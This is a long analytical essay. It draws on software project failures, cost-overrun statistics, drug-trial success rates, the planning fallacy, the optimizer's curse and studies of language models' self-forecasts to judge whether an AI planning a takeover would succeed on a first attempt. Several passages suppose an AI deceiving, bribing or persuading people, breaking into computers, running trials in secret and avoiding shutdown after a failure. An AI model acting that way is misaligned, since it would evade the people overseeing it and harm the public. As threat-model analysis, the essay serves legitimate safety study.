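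One routine converted a value related to horizontal speed to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot be larger than 32,767. The value had always fitted on the Ariane 4, but the Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so the number became too large and the unit shut down. The spare unit could not take over because it had the same fault, and the two shut down one data cycle apart, according to BTW Media's summary of the inquiry. The Ariane 5 did not need this routine after lift-off.

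The engineers already had the facts they needed to prevent the failure. They knew the rocket's planned path but had left it out of the specification for these units, and their flight simulations used simulated readings instead of the real equipment. This Day in Aviation reproduces the board's finding that adequate testing could have detected the fault. A better reasoner with the same documents might also have caught it, if it had thought to question code that had always worked.

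### How often software projects fail

HealthCare.gov, TSB and Ariane 5 are famous because they failed, so they can't provide a base rate. The best-known statistics come from the Standish Group, an American consultancy that has published its CHAOS reports since 1994. *Assessing IT Project Success*, by Varajão and Trigo, gives the 2020 edition's figures as 31% of projects successful, 50% "challenged" and 19% failed.

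The Standish Group originally counted a software project as successful if it finished on time and on budget with every feature in the first specification. It later replaced the condition about features with "a satisfactory result". Its *CHAOS Report 2015* gives a 2015 success rate of 36% under the old definition and 29% under the new one, with 19% of projects failing under both. Many of the rest, which Standish calls "challenged", may only have been late.

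Eveleens and Verhoef applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 projects. In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010), they conclude that the resulting success rates did not reflect how those projects had gone. One problem is that the rates depend on how people forecast as well as how they build. Suppose a company's cost forecasts are too low for half its projects and too high for the other half, and the same is true of its time forecasts, independently of cost. Only a quarter of its projects will meet both forecasts, even though the forecasts are unbiased. If its managers doubled every estimate, its success rate would be much higher.

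The Norwegian researchers Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken disputed the average cost overrun of 189% that the Standish Group reported in 1994. Other surveys of the period had found about 33%, and the two researchers suspected that Standish had collected too many stories of failure.

Varajão and Trigo's own survey, by contrast, probably overstates success. They asked project managers about 193 completed projects, and 62% of the answers were in the top two of seven levels of success. Clients were known to be using the results of 82% of the projects. But most respondents were rating projects they had managed themselves, and the survey left out cancelled projects.

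### What a few disasters do to an average

Cost records are less subjective. Flyvbjerg and Budzier examined 1,471 projects and found an average overrun of 27%. One project in six was a "black swan", with an average overrun of 200%. Those projects alone add 33 points to the overall average (200 ÷ 6), so the other five-sixths must have finished about 8% under budget on average.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects. The median project cost what its planners estimated, but on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. In the most extreme case, a small job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

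Above twice the estimate, the overruns roughly follow a *power law*, in which very large values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. Of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the fitted share that cost more than x times the estimate is

share = (x / 2)^(−1.3)

By this formula, about 41% of them cost more than four times the estimate and 5% cost more than 20 times.

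An average means little when a single case can dominate it. If 99 projects cost exactly what their planners expected and one costs 280 times as much, the average for the 100 is 3.8 times the estimate. Without that project it is 1.0. Another sample of 100 could easily contain no such case, so a company could conclude from its own record that it was safe. In part of the tail, the fitted curve is so flat that it has no finite average, and the average of a growing sample would tend to keep rising. That part of the fit is based on fewer projects, and real budgets are finite, but a small sample can still mislead.

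Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns happen when trouble in one component spreads to others that depend on it. They simulated projects with 300 components, in which one component affected 75 others and about half affected none. A single random fault in each simulated project produced a similar pattern of overruns. This shows the mechanism could work, though the researchers chose the connections and the range of possible faults themselves.

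The sample also has gaps. Only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to take part, and there were no data on cancelled projects, so the true record is probably worse. The projects all finished by 2014, long before AI agents wrote much software. The data measure spending, not whether the systems worked on their first day, so they are better evidence that a few projects go disastrously wrong than that most first launches fail.

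Novelty may make disasters more likely. *Overspend?* (2013), an analysis of public-sector projects, found that projects their staff called unique were three times as likely to become black swans. Some staff may have used the word to excuse a project already in trouble. The analysis also found the highest risk among projects that installed standard software, perhaps because managers expected them to be easy.

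### Making the first attempt small

Developers have several ways to avoid an all-or-nothing launch. In a *staged release*, they give the new system to a few users and add more if it works well. In *parallel running*, the old and new systems do the same work, and staff compare the results while still relying on the old one. A *rollback* returns everyone to the old system if the new one fails. In an account quoted by Computer Weekly, IBM told the TSB investigation how it had combined these methods for another financial company. It ran several trial migrations and reversed each one, then opened the new platform to project members, staff and selected customers before everyone else.

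A small release can reveal a fault while few customers are exposed to it. A fault that affects one customer in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 customers (1 − 0.999^3000). It would probably affect about three of them, compared with roughly 5,000 if a bank the size of TSB moved everyone at once. But 3,000 customers won't overload a system built for five million. To find its limits safely, the developers have to add users in steps and watch how the response time changes.

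An official at the US health department said afterwards that "launching to 300 million Americans on day one was a crazy idea". CMS could have opened the site to one state at a time or limited the number of visitors each day. TSB had less freedom, because customers' payments and balances change constantly. A bank that wants to be able to return to its old system has to keep that system running after the switch, and to return it has to copy over every transaction made on the new one.

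A staged release works only if a small version of the operation resembles the full one and its failures are visible, minor and reversible. Engineers can't launch a small part of a rocket first, although the Ariane engineers could have tested the real guidance units against a simulated flight. An army can land a small force first, but the defenders will then expect the rest. The people affected also have to allow another try. Bank customers usually do, but the first raid to rescue Luke Somers may have made his captors readier for the second. A planner with an opponent can use a staged release only if the early stages look harmless or the opponent can't do much about them.

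## Drug development as a test of what intelligence can do without experiments

Regulators require drug companies to start small, which the managers of HealthCare.gov did not do. A new medicine goes first to a few dozen people, then to a few hundred, and only then to larger groups. Commercial databases record the results of thousands of these attempts, so drug trials are the best-counted case of expert plans being tried on a system that nobody fully understands, the human body. Before a company gives a drug to its first volunteer, its scientists have usually spent years studying the disease, adjusting the molecule and testing it in animals. Their success rate in human trials shows how much knowledge and reasoning can achieve before the decisive experiment.

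### From the first volunteer to approval

In Phase I, a company mainly checks that the drug is safe and finds out how the body absorbs and removes it. In Phase II, it looks for signs that the drug works. In Phase III, it tries to confirm this in more patients, usually by comparing the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. It then applies to a regulator for permission to sell the drug.

The most widely cited figures come from a study by BIO, an American biotechnology trade association, with the data company Informa and the analytics firm QLS. It covers 9,704 programmes between 2011 and 2020, where a *programme* is one drug tested against one disease.

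| Stage | Share that advance | Left out of 1,000 programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52% | 520 |
| Phase II | 29% | 150 |
| Phase III | 58% | 87 |
| Regulator's decision | 91% | 79 |

Multiplying the success rates of each stage gives a programme entering Phase I a 7.9% chance of approval. Most drugs that fail in Phase II had looked promising in the laboratory and in animals. Phase III largely repeats Phase II with more patients, yet about four in ten programmes fail there, partly because a drug can do well in a small trial by luck.

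Other estimates are higher. BIO reported 9.6% in an earlier edition, and *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) gives 13.8%, based on records of more than 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015. The usual method of multiplying the rates for each phase gives only 6.9% for the same records.

The difference comes from missing records. Suppose 100 programmes enter Phase II and 50 advance, but the database is missing the Phase II records of 20 that advanced. The remaining records show 30 successes in 80, or 38% instead of 50%. Wong and colleagues assumed that a drug seen in Phase III must have passed Phase II, and filled in the missing records. But they could not add programmes that failed and were never recorded, so their method may overestimate the success rate.

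The rate also depends on what counts as one attempt, as it did for rockets. A company may try a drug against ten diseases and win approval for one, which counts as nine failures and one success. When Wong and colleagues counted only each drug's lead disease, the success rate rose to 21.6%. Success rates also varied by field, from 3.4% for cancer programmes to 33.4% for vaccines against infections.

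### Why candidates fail

Most drug failures have biological causes, mostly that the drug does too little good or too much harm. Companies also drop drugs because the market has changed or the money has run out, but less often. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) combined 32 publications on drug failures since 1963 and found that, on average, 77% of failures were biological. The true share may be higher, because the paper classed undisclosed reasons as non-biological.

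They also found that drug developers were no better at picking candidates in the 2010s than in the 1960s. On average, about 90% of candidates failed in the 1960s, about 80% in the 1970s and 1980s, and about 91% in the 2010s. The early figures come from surveys of a few hundred drugs at most, so the dip may not be real.

Filipova and colleagues conclude that animal tests predict human responses poorly. Several of these researchers disclose that they belong to organizations that promote or develop alternatives to animal tests. Failures in human trials also don't show how many worse drugs the animal tests had already screened out. But 90% of the drugs that reach human trials still fail, so all the evidence available beforehand, including animal tests, leaves a large gap in knowledge.

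### Better tools and fewer drugs per dollar

If faster research closed that gap, drug development should have become much more productive. Chemists can now make and test far more molecules than they could in 1950, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years from 1950, according to a 2012 paper by Jack Scannell and colleagues, summarized in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. Over 60 years, that is a fall of about a hundredfold. Scannell and colleagues called the trend *Eroom's law*, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law, which describes the steady growth in computing power. The decline seems to have levelled off after about 2010.

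Between 1963 and 2010, output per dollar fell by a factor of nearly 40, but the failure rate was about the same at both ends of the period. Eroom's law must therefore be mainly the result of each attempt becoming more expensive. Yao (2021), in *Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov*, highlights three of the causes that the 2012 paper proposes. New drugs have to improve on old ones that are still on sale and often cheap. Regulators demand more evidence. Companies also moved towards choosing a single molecule in the body, called a *target*, and screening huge numbers of chemicals for one that acts on it, although they still understood the disease poorly.

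Only the last cause has much to do with the limits of reasoning. Tougher competition and stricter rules would have raised costs even if scientists had become better at predicting what works, so Eroom's law is weaker evidence of those limits than it first appears.

A short sum shows why mass screening can disappoint. Suppose one candidate in 50 would work in patients, and the laboratory tests pass 90% of the good candidates and 20% of the bad ones. Of those that pass, the share that would work is

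(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2) = 0.018 / 0.214 = 8.4%

Screening ten times as many candidates gives the company ten times as many to choose from, but still only 8.4% of them will work. If better tests passed only 10% of the bad candidates, the share would rise to 15.5%. A planner that generates a million ideas an hour has the same problem if it can't reliably tell the good ones from the bad.

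### Experiments that nature has already done

The best-documented way to pick better drug candidates uses human genetics. People inherit different versions of the same gene, and some versions make a protein weaker or stronger. For example, people born with a broken copy of the gene PCSK9 have unusually low cholesterol and few heart attacks. This gave companies evidence of the long-term effects of weakening the gene's protein in humans before they developed drugs to block it.

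Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, checked 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease for genetic evidence linking the two. They found it for 7.3% of the pairings. Programmes with this support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from Phase I to approval. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from a catalogue of mostly rare inherited conditions, for which researchers can usually be more confident which gene is responsible. In most disease areas, genetic support made the most difference in Phases II and III, which test whether a drug works.

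Most programmes with genetic support still fail. If about one programme in 20 has it, and 10% of all programmes succeed, a factor of 2.6 implies success rates of about 9% without support and 24% with it. A genetic link is also far from enough to produce a drug. Minikel and colleagues give the example of type 2 diabetes, which large population surveys had linked to 217 genes before 2020. Among the genes that did not also have evidence from a rare inherited condition, only one was the target of a marketed diabetes drug.

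The factor of 2.6 is a retrospective estimate, and in most cases researchers discovered the genetic evidence after a company had already chosen its target. It is therefore unclear how much a company would gain by choosing targets with genetic support from the start, a caveat that *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* raises about earlier studies of this kind. Companies had barely begun to choose targets this way at the time of Minikel and colleagues' analysis, when 4.8% of active programmes had genetic support, compared with 4.2% of those no longer in development.

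Genetic support mainly gives drug developers better data. Reasoning alone could not have shown how people fare without PCSK9, so geneticists had to find such people and measure them. But much of this evidence is now in databases, and a planner can use it without running its own experiments. A better reasoner would have some advantage here because it could find and combine results that others had overlooked.

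The drug company AstraZeneca improved its results by changing how it selected drug candidates. After reviewing its failures, it told its teams to show that each drug had the right target, reached the right tissue, was safe enough and had commercial potential, and that they had identified the right patients. The company reported that the share of its candidates that went from selection through Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. In the set compiled by Filipova and colleagues, 78.3% of the 102 AstraZeneca candidates from 2012–2016 failed, while nearly every other failure rate since 2000 is between 87% and 95%.

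The improvement came partly from more data, because the rules made teams collect evidence they might have skipped. It also came from better judgement, since AstraZeneca became more willing to drop weak candidates. Nearly four in five candidates still failed, however. The company was also measuring its own success, and it started from an unusually bad period, so its results might have improved somewhat anyway.

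### Drugs designed with AI

Scannell argued in an essay for the OECD that AI would probably have a modest effect on drug discovery in the near term. Jayatunga and colleagues published the best-known count of trial results in 2024. They reviewed the projects of more than 100 biotechnology companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. Of the 24 that had completed Phase I, 21 succeeded (88%), and of the ten that had completed Phase II, four succeeded (40%).

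*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* sets out the usual interpretation, that Phase I results depend mostly on the molecule and Phase II results on whether the target matters in the disease. AI seems to help chemists make molecules with suitable drug properties, but it has not yet been shown to identify which targets are worth pursuing.

The Phase I result may also have an explanation other than AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Bender and colleagues that most of these programmes use well-understood biology and chemistry, which are less likely to cause safety problems. Such programmes should do well in Phase I with or without AI.

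If drugs discovered with AI kept these success rates and then did as well as other drugs in the later stages, their overall chance would more than double:

| Assumption | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Regulator | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All programmes, 2011–2020 | 52% | 29% | 58% | 91% | 7.9% |
| AI helps in Phase I only | 88% | 29% | 58% | 91% | 13% |
| AI rates in Phases I and II | 88% | 40% | 58% | 91% | 18% |

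The middle row matters because Jayatunga and colleagues considered 40% typical for Phase II, so the improvement on BIO's 29% may come only from a different way of counting. The sample is also only ten, and four successes are consistent with a true rate from about 17% to 69%, which would put the overall chance of success between 8% and 32%. Even an overall chance of 18% would mean that more than four out of five programmes fail.

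Several AI-discovered drugs have since disappointed. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy and that Exscientia stopped work on a cancer drug after a competitor's results suggested the approach was not effective enough. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that the developers of DSP-1181 abandoned it after Phase I even though it had looked safe.

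The clearest late-stage success is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it using AI and physics-based simulation, and Takeda bought it for $4 billion. In two Phase III trials, 61% and 52% of patients taking it had at least a 90% improvement in their symptoms after 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on a placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). Takeda then compared it directly with Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that acts on the same target. More than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Takeda expects a decision from the US Food and Drug Administration in the first quarter of 2027.

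Zasocitinib fits the usual interpretation well. Trials of Sotyktu had already shown that blocking the same target treats psoriasis, so the designers' task was to make a better molecule for a proven target.

Rentosertib is a harder test. Insilico Medicine used AI both to design the molecule and to choose its target, a protein called TNIK, to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The lead investigator of the Phase III trial, quoted by Insilico Medicine (2026), says nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. *Redefining drug discovery* describes the drug's first trial in patients, which enrolled 71 people at 21 sites in China. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that after 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo had lost 20.3 millilitres.

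The result is encouraging, but the trial divided its patients into four groups, so each average comes from only about 18 people. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a plan to enrol 320 patients in a Phase III trial and treat them for 52 weeks. The first patient received the drug in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years if all goes well. If the drug works, AI will have helped to answer the kind of biological question on which drugs usually fail in Phase II, but one success would not show how many other targets chosen by AI had failed.

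### From drugs to an AI's plans

The record supports part of titotal's argument about band gaps and passwords. Thousands of well-trained people with large budgets and strong incentives to be right predict what a molecule will do in a patient, and they are usually wrong, mostly because nobody had yet measured the relevant facts about the body. More computing power and better chemistry have made some steps easier, but the best-documented way to pick better candidates relies on genetic data from real people. Faster thinking also does little to shorten the final experiment, because a 52-week trial takes 52 weeks however quickly someone analyses the results. An AI whose plan depended on an untested biological effect would face the same problem, and it would also have to run its trials in secret.

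But success rates for drugs do not transfer directly to a bid for power, partly because people can resist on purpose. A tumour may evolve resistance to a drug, but people might discover an AI's plan and set a trap, which suggests that a takeover would be harder than a drug programme. On the other hand, an AI could deceive, bribe or persuade people, and these methods don't work on biological systems.

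Drug companies also choose to start programmes that will probably fail. Suppose a programme costs $150 million on average, counting those that stop early, and an approved drug earns $3 billion. A 7.9% chance of approval is then worth $237 million, and the company should go ahead at any chance above 5%. The low success rate therefore partly reflects how little a programme costs compared with what an approved drug earns. An AI that could wait would have good reason to reject a plan with an 8% chance of success if people would shut it down after a failure.

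It is hard to say how much a cautious planner could improve its odds. AstraZeneca's experience suggests that pickier companies succeed more often, but no drug company has tried to pursue only drugs it was nearly sure would work, because most of the profit is in treatments that nobody else has found.

A failed trial also doesn't necessarily mean that the planners reasoned badly. Many targets have no useful effect on the disease, so no drug aimed at them could have worked. A perfect reasoner with the same evidence might also have correctly given a candidate one chance in ten, though it would not have mistaken that candidate for a safe bet. Drug trials test how much the available evidence reveals about the body, as well as how well the planners use it. They are weaker evidence about a planner that is free to avoid the unknown parts.

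An AI would often have that freedom. A drug has to correct one process in a sick body without upsetting the others, whereas an attacker only has to do damage, and people already know many ways to do that. An AI could also use methods that involve no new biology, such as breaking into computers or winning over officials. The record of drug development is therefore most relevant to plans like Yudkowsky's scenario of emailed DNA sequences, in which several untested biological steps all have to work the first time.

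## The planning fallacy, and whether an AI planner escapes it

Drug companies expect most of their candidates to fail and budget accordingly. Many other planners predict that their own project will go faster, cheaper or better than similar ones, even when they know that those went badly. Psychologists call this the *planning fallacy*. Kahneman and Tversky described it in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for a US military research agency that they published as a paper in 1979. They had noticed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, even though they have often missed their own schedules.

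If people launch bad plans because of human hopes and habits, an AI might launch fewer of them, and the failure rate of human first attempts would overstate its chance of failure. But if part of the error comes from choosing among plans with imperfect information, an AI would make that error too.

### Thirty-seven theses

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students finishing undergraduate theses at a Canadian university. They asked each student for three dates: their most accurate prediction of when they would hand in the thesis, the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and the date if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

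| Forecast | Average predicted days | Average actual days | Finished in the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| If everything went badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

Fewer than half of the students met even their worst-case date. The averages also understate the delays, because they leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later.

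Only three in ten students finished their theses by the date they gave as their best guess. About half would have done so if the students had correctly judged the middle of the range, so the average delay was not just the result of a few very late theses. The forecasts were still informative, because students who predicted a later date usually did finish later (the correlation was 0.77).

Students also underestimated how long smaller tasks would take. In a second study, they expected to finish jobs such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment in 5.0 days on average, but took 9.2. They felt 74% sure of meeting their predictions for academic work, but met 37% of them. *Backward planning*, a later journal article, reports that researchers have found the bias across a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

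### Why people underestimate

Kahneman and Tversky blamed the planning fallacy on what psychologists now call the *inside view*, forecasting from the details of one's own plan. A planner imagines the steps and adds up how long each should take, ignoring possible disturbances because each looks unlikely. But when there are many, as in a raid with many steps, the chance that at least one will happen may be high. Planners who know this often add extra time, but Kahneman and Tversky thought they rarely add enough, because they stay close to their original estimate.

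Buehler and colleagues tested this by asking 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about how the work would go, 3% were about what might get in the way and 7% were about earlier assignments. The students also gave more temporary and specific reasons for a time they had finished late than for a friend's lateness. Someone who blames last month's delay on a visit from relatives has no reason to expect a delay this month.

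Another explanation is motivated optimism. People may want to finish early so much that they come to believe they will, or may make a hopeful prediction to look good. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that wishful thinking sometimes plays a part, but noted that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it. In the study of everyday tasks, Buehler and colleagues told some students that their predictions would be checked for accuracy, but this made no difference. A reader's comment on LessWrong's *Planning fallacy* mentions an experiment with the opposite result, in which people who predicted anonymously showed no optimism, but the comment only repeats a summary from Wikipedia.

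People who predicted when somebody else would finish overestimated the time. This fits both explanations, since an observer has less reason to hope for an early finish and knows less about the plan.

Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that promoters of large public projects may also understate costs on purpose to win approval. In 1969 the mayor of Montreal said that the 1976 Olympics would cost $120 million and could no more have a deficit than a man could have a baby. The stadium's retractable roof alone cost that much and was 13 years late. We can't tell from these figures whether he believed his forecast.

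A planner who deliberately understates an estimate is lying to other people, and may privately know the odds quite well. Overruns on dams, railways and power stations therefore can't show how badly the planners misjudged their projects, because the published estimates may not be what they believed. The thesis students are better evidence of honest error, since a low estimate would not have won them any money.

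### Reference-class forecasting

The proposed remedy is the *outside view*, forecasting from the record of similar cases. A planner using it asks how long such projects usually take, without trying to guess what will go wrong with this one. *Reference-class forecasting* is a procedure for doing this.

Kahneman and Tversky's example is a publisher predicting the sales of a book. The publisher first chooses a reference class, such as recent books on the same topic, and finds that they sell 4,000 copies on average. From reading the manuscript, the publisher would guess 12,000. The next step is to judge how reliable such guesses are. If the publisher could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, Kahneman and Tversky turn that into a reliability score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast keeps that fraction of the distance from the average:

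4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

A publisher who could do no better than a coin toss would score zero and should predict 4,000 for every book.

*Planning for the planning fallacy*, from the Project Management Institute, describes a simpler version that Flyvbjerg and colleagues have applied to large projects. They compared the predicted and actual costs of many past projects. Suppose 80% of similar projects cost no more than 1.5 times their estimates. A planner who estimates £100 million and will accept a 20% chance of going over budget should then set aside £150 million.

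Another of Buehler and colleagues' studies provides the best experimental evidence here that the outside view helps. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer exercise, due in one or two weeks, and the computer secretly recorded when each student finished. Some students first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. Others also worked out what that record implied for this exercise and described how it might happen again.

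| Before predicting, students | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss, early or late | Finished in the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Recalled them and applied them | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |

Recalling past experience made little difference to the students' forecasts. Applying that experience to the forecasts removed the optimistic bias but did not reduce the average error, because the students were now too pessimistic about as often as they were too optimistic. Removing the bias still matters to a planner deciding whether to go ahead. But results from a one-hour exercise may not hold for a dam or a military operation, and Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had systematically evaluated their own procedure. A proper test would compare inside and outside forecasts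 for the same large projects, made before anyone knew the results.

People can learn to forecast well under the right conditions. Kahneman and Tversky describe studies in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained a quantity such as the population of a country. The true figure typically fell outside more than 25% of those ranges, when it should have fallen outside 2%. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature gave ranges that were wrong about as often as they expected. They see similar conditions repeatedly and learn the result within a day, whereas someone planning a novel operation has few close precedents and may get the result only once.

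It can also be hard to say which cases are similar. Many cases in a wide class may have little in common with the new one, while a narrower, more relevant class has fewer cases and may contain nothing as extreme as what is about to happen. For the first flight of a rocket, the estimated failure rate went from about 10% to about 50% depending on the class chosen. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that changing the units can help. The costs of a new kind of aircraft and a new drug are hard to compare in dollars, but we can compare the percentages by which the two projects exceeded their budgets, and the causes of unrealistic planning may be much the same.

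### The optimizer's curse

A planner with no hopes, habits or audience can still be too optimistic. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens whenever a planner picks the option with the highest uncertain estimate and believes that estimate, even if the estimates are right on average.

Suppose a planner compares ten plans, each of which really has a 50% chance of success. Its estimates are too high as often as they are too low, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About two-thirds of the estimates are therefore within 10 points of the truth. By luck, some plans look better than they are, and the planner chooses the one that looks best. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so the winner looks like

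50 + 1.54 × 10 = 65.4

or about 65%. It still has a 50% chance.

The Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer’s curse* quotes Smith and Winkler's own example, in which the best-looking of three equal options appears 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. The error grows as the planner considers more plans:

| Equally good plans compared | How good the winner looks | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
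| 3 | 58% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 100 | 75% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 50% |

An AI that could generate and compare a thousand plans would therefore have more reason to distrust its favourite than a general with three. The curse is weaker if some plans really are much better than others, because a far better plan is usually chosen for its real value. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper fixes a simulation error that had made the published figures wrong, but confirms that the disappointment gets smaller as the true values move further apart.

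Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine an estimate with what the planner knew beforehand. In the simplest case, the planner shrinks each estimate towards the average for similar plans:

corrected estimate = m + w × (estimate − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the average chance of success in the class, τ is the standard deviation of the true chances and σ is the standard deviation of the planner's errors. In the example, all the plans are equally good, so τ is zero. That makes w zero and the corrected estimate 50% for every plan.

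If the true chances vary by as much as the errors do (τ = σ = 10), then w is one half. The best-looking of ten plans then has an estimated chance of 72% on average and a true chance of about 61%, which matches the formula. Choosing the highest estimate is still worthwhile, because 61% is better than the average of 50%, but the planner should believe only half of the apparent advantage.

The correction can also change which plan looks best. Suppose a familiar plan has an estimated 62% chance of success, with an error of 3 points, and a novel one has an estimated 65% chance, with an error of 10. If the class average is 50% and τ is 10, the familiar plan's estimate shrinks to 61% and the novel one's to 57.5%. A planner who skips the correction will tend to choose novel plans too often, because their estimates have larger errors and can be further above the true odds by luck.

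To use the formula, the planner has to know m and τ, and the plans themselves provide some information about them. If ten estimates differ by no more than the planner's usual error, the plans are probably about equally good. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a separate paper a year later. This kind of analysis estimates the class and its members together.

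But comparing the plans can't reveal a mistake that affects them all. If the planner wrongly believes that the other side won't resist, it may overestimate the chance of success of all ten plans by 20 percentage points. The average estimate will then be 70%, and the planner will shrink its estimates towards 70% instead of 50%. Only the results of past cases can show that plans of this kind succeed half the time, so the planner needs a reference class to correct its estimates fully.

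A second estimate of the winning plan would also help. If its errors are independent of the first estimate's, it will average 50%, because the plan wasn't chosen for its score on that estimate. A human commander can get one from an outside reviewer. An AI can ask another copy of itself, but the copy would probably have the same misconceptions.

### Language models and time

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1) how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them. The tasks covered exam questions, programming, office work and research. Each model then did each task in a separate run with no time limit.

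| Model | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median actual time | Average forecast ÷ actual time | Typical miss, too high or too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | about 3 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 1.4 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 1.3 | 2.6 times |

The last two columns use geometric averages, so in the column for forecast divided by actual time, a forecast of twice the true time cancels out one of half the true time. The models overestimate how long they will take, whereas the students underestimated. The models' forecasts are still longer for tasks that take longer. When one task took twice as long as another, its forecast was typically about 1.9 times as long for Sol and Fable and 2.2 times as long for Astra.

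Dividing all of Fable's forecasts by 1.3 would remove their average bias, but most of the typical error would remain, as it did for the students who applied their past experience. A similar correction would improve Sol's forecasts more, because most of them are too high by a large factor.

Astra was much better at working for a set time than at predicting how long it would need. When asked to work for a particular duration, it typically missed by a factor of only 1.18. It sometimes did this by waiting. In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish and then slept. An AI with this skill could keep separate parts of an operation on schedule without being able to predict how long each would take. The study has limits. For example, it covers models from only two companies, and running time depends on how fast the company's computers are.

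An earlier study, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), found larger errors on shorter tasks. It gave four models 68 tasks that took between one and 90 seconds. The paper's headline result, that models overestimate by a factor of four to seven, applies only to the two larger ones. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times too high and GPT-4o's 3.6 times, while the two small open models guessed somewhat low. On six longer tasks that required tools, forecasts were wrong by a factor of five to ten.

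Garikaparthi also asked which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 of the pairs, the task that looked harder was quicker, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only two of those. It seems to have judged time by how hard each task looked.

Garikaparthi's explanation is that a model was trained on a lot of text about how long people take to do things, but has no direct information about its own speed. The same model may also run faster or slower on different hardware. On this explanation, the model takes an outside view but uses the wrong reference class. The models do make some allowance for being faster than people. In a preliminary test by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, the older Fable 5 gave estimates about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself, and Sol gave estimates about three times longer.

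These errors may be fairly easy to fix, because a developer could give a model the records of its own past runs. They also concern only the model's own running time. A plan that requires people to build a factory or pass a law can go only as fast as those people work, so human records are the right reference class for it.

### Language models and success

In the first of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of succeeding at 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated how often it would succeed, although most models' estimates distinguished easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend.

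In the second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row and could accept or decline each one. It gained $1 if it accepted a job and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. A model that believed it had a 70% chance of succeeding at a typical job would expect to make 40 cents per job it accepted, but it would roughly break even.

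After each job it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded. Several models, notably Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, began to decline more offers and earned more. They mainly became more cautious, and got only slightly better at recognizing which jobs they could do. Even after failing about half the time, every model still predicted success on more than half the jobs on average. Similarly, the students who recalled their late assignments still made the usual optimistic forecast.

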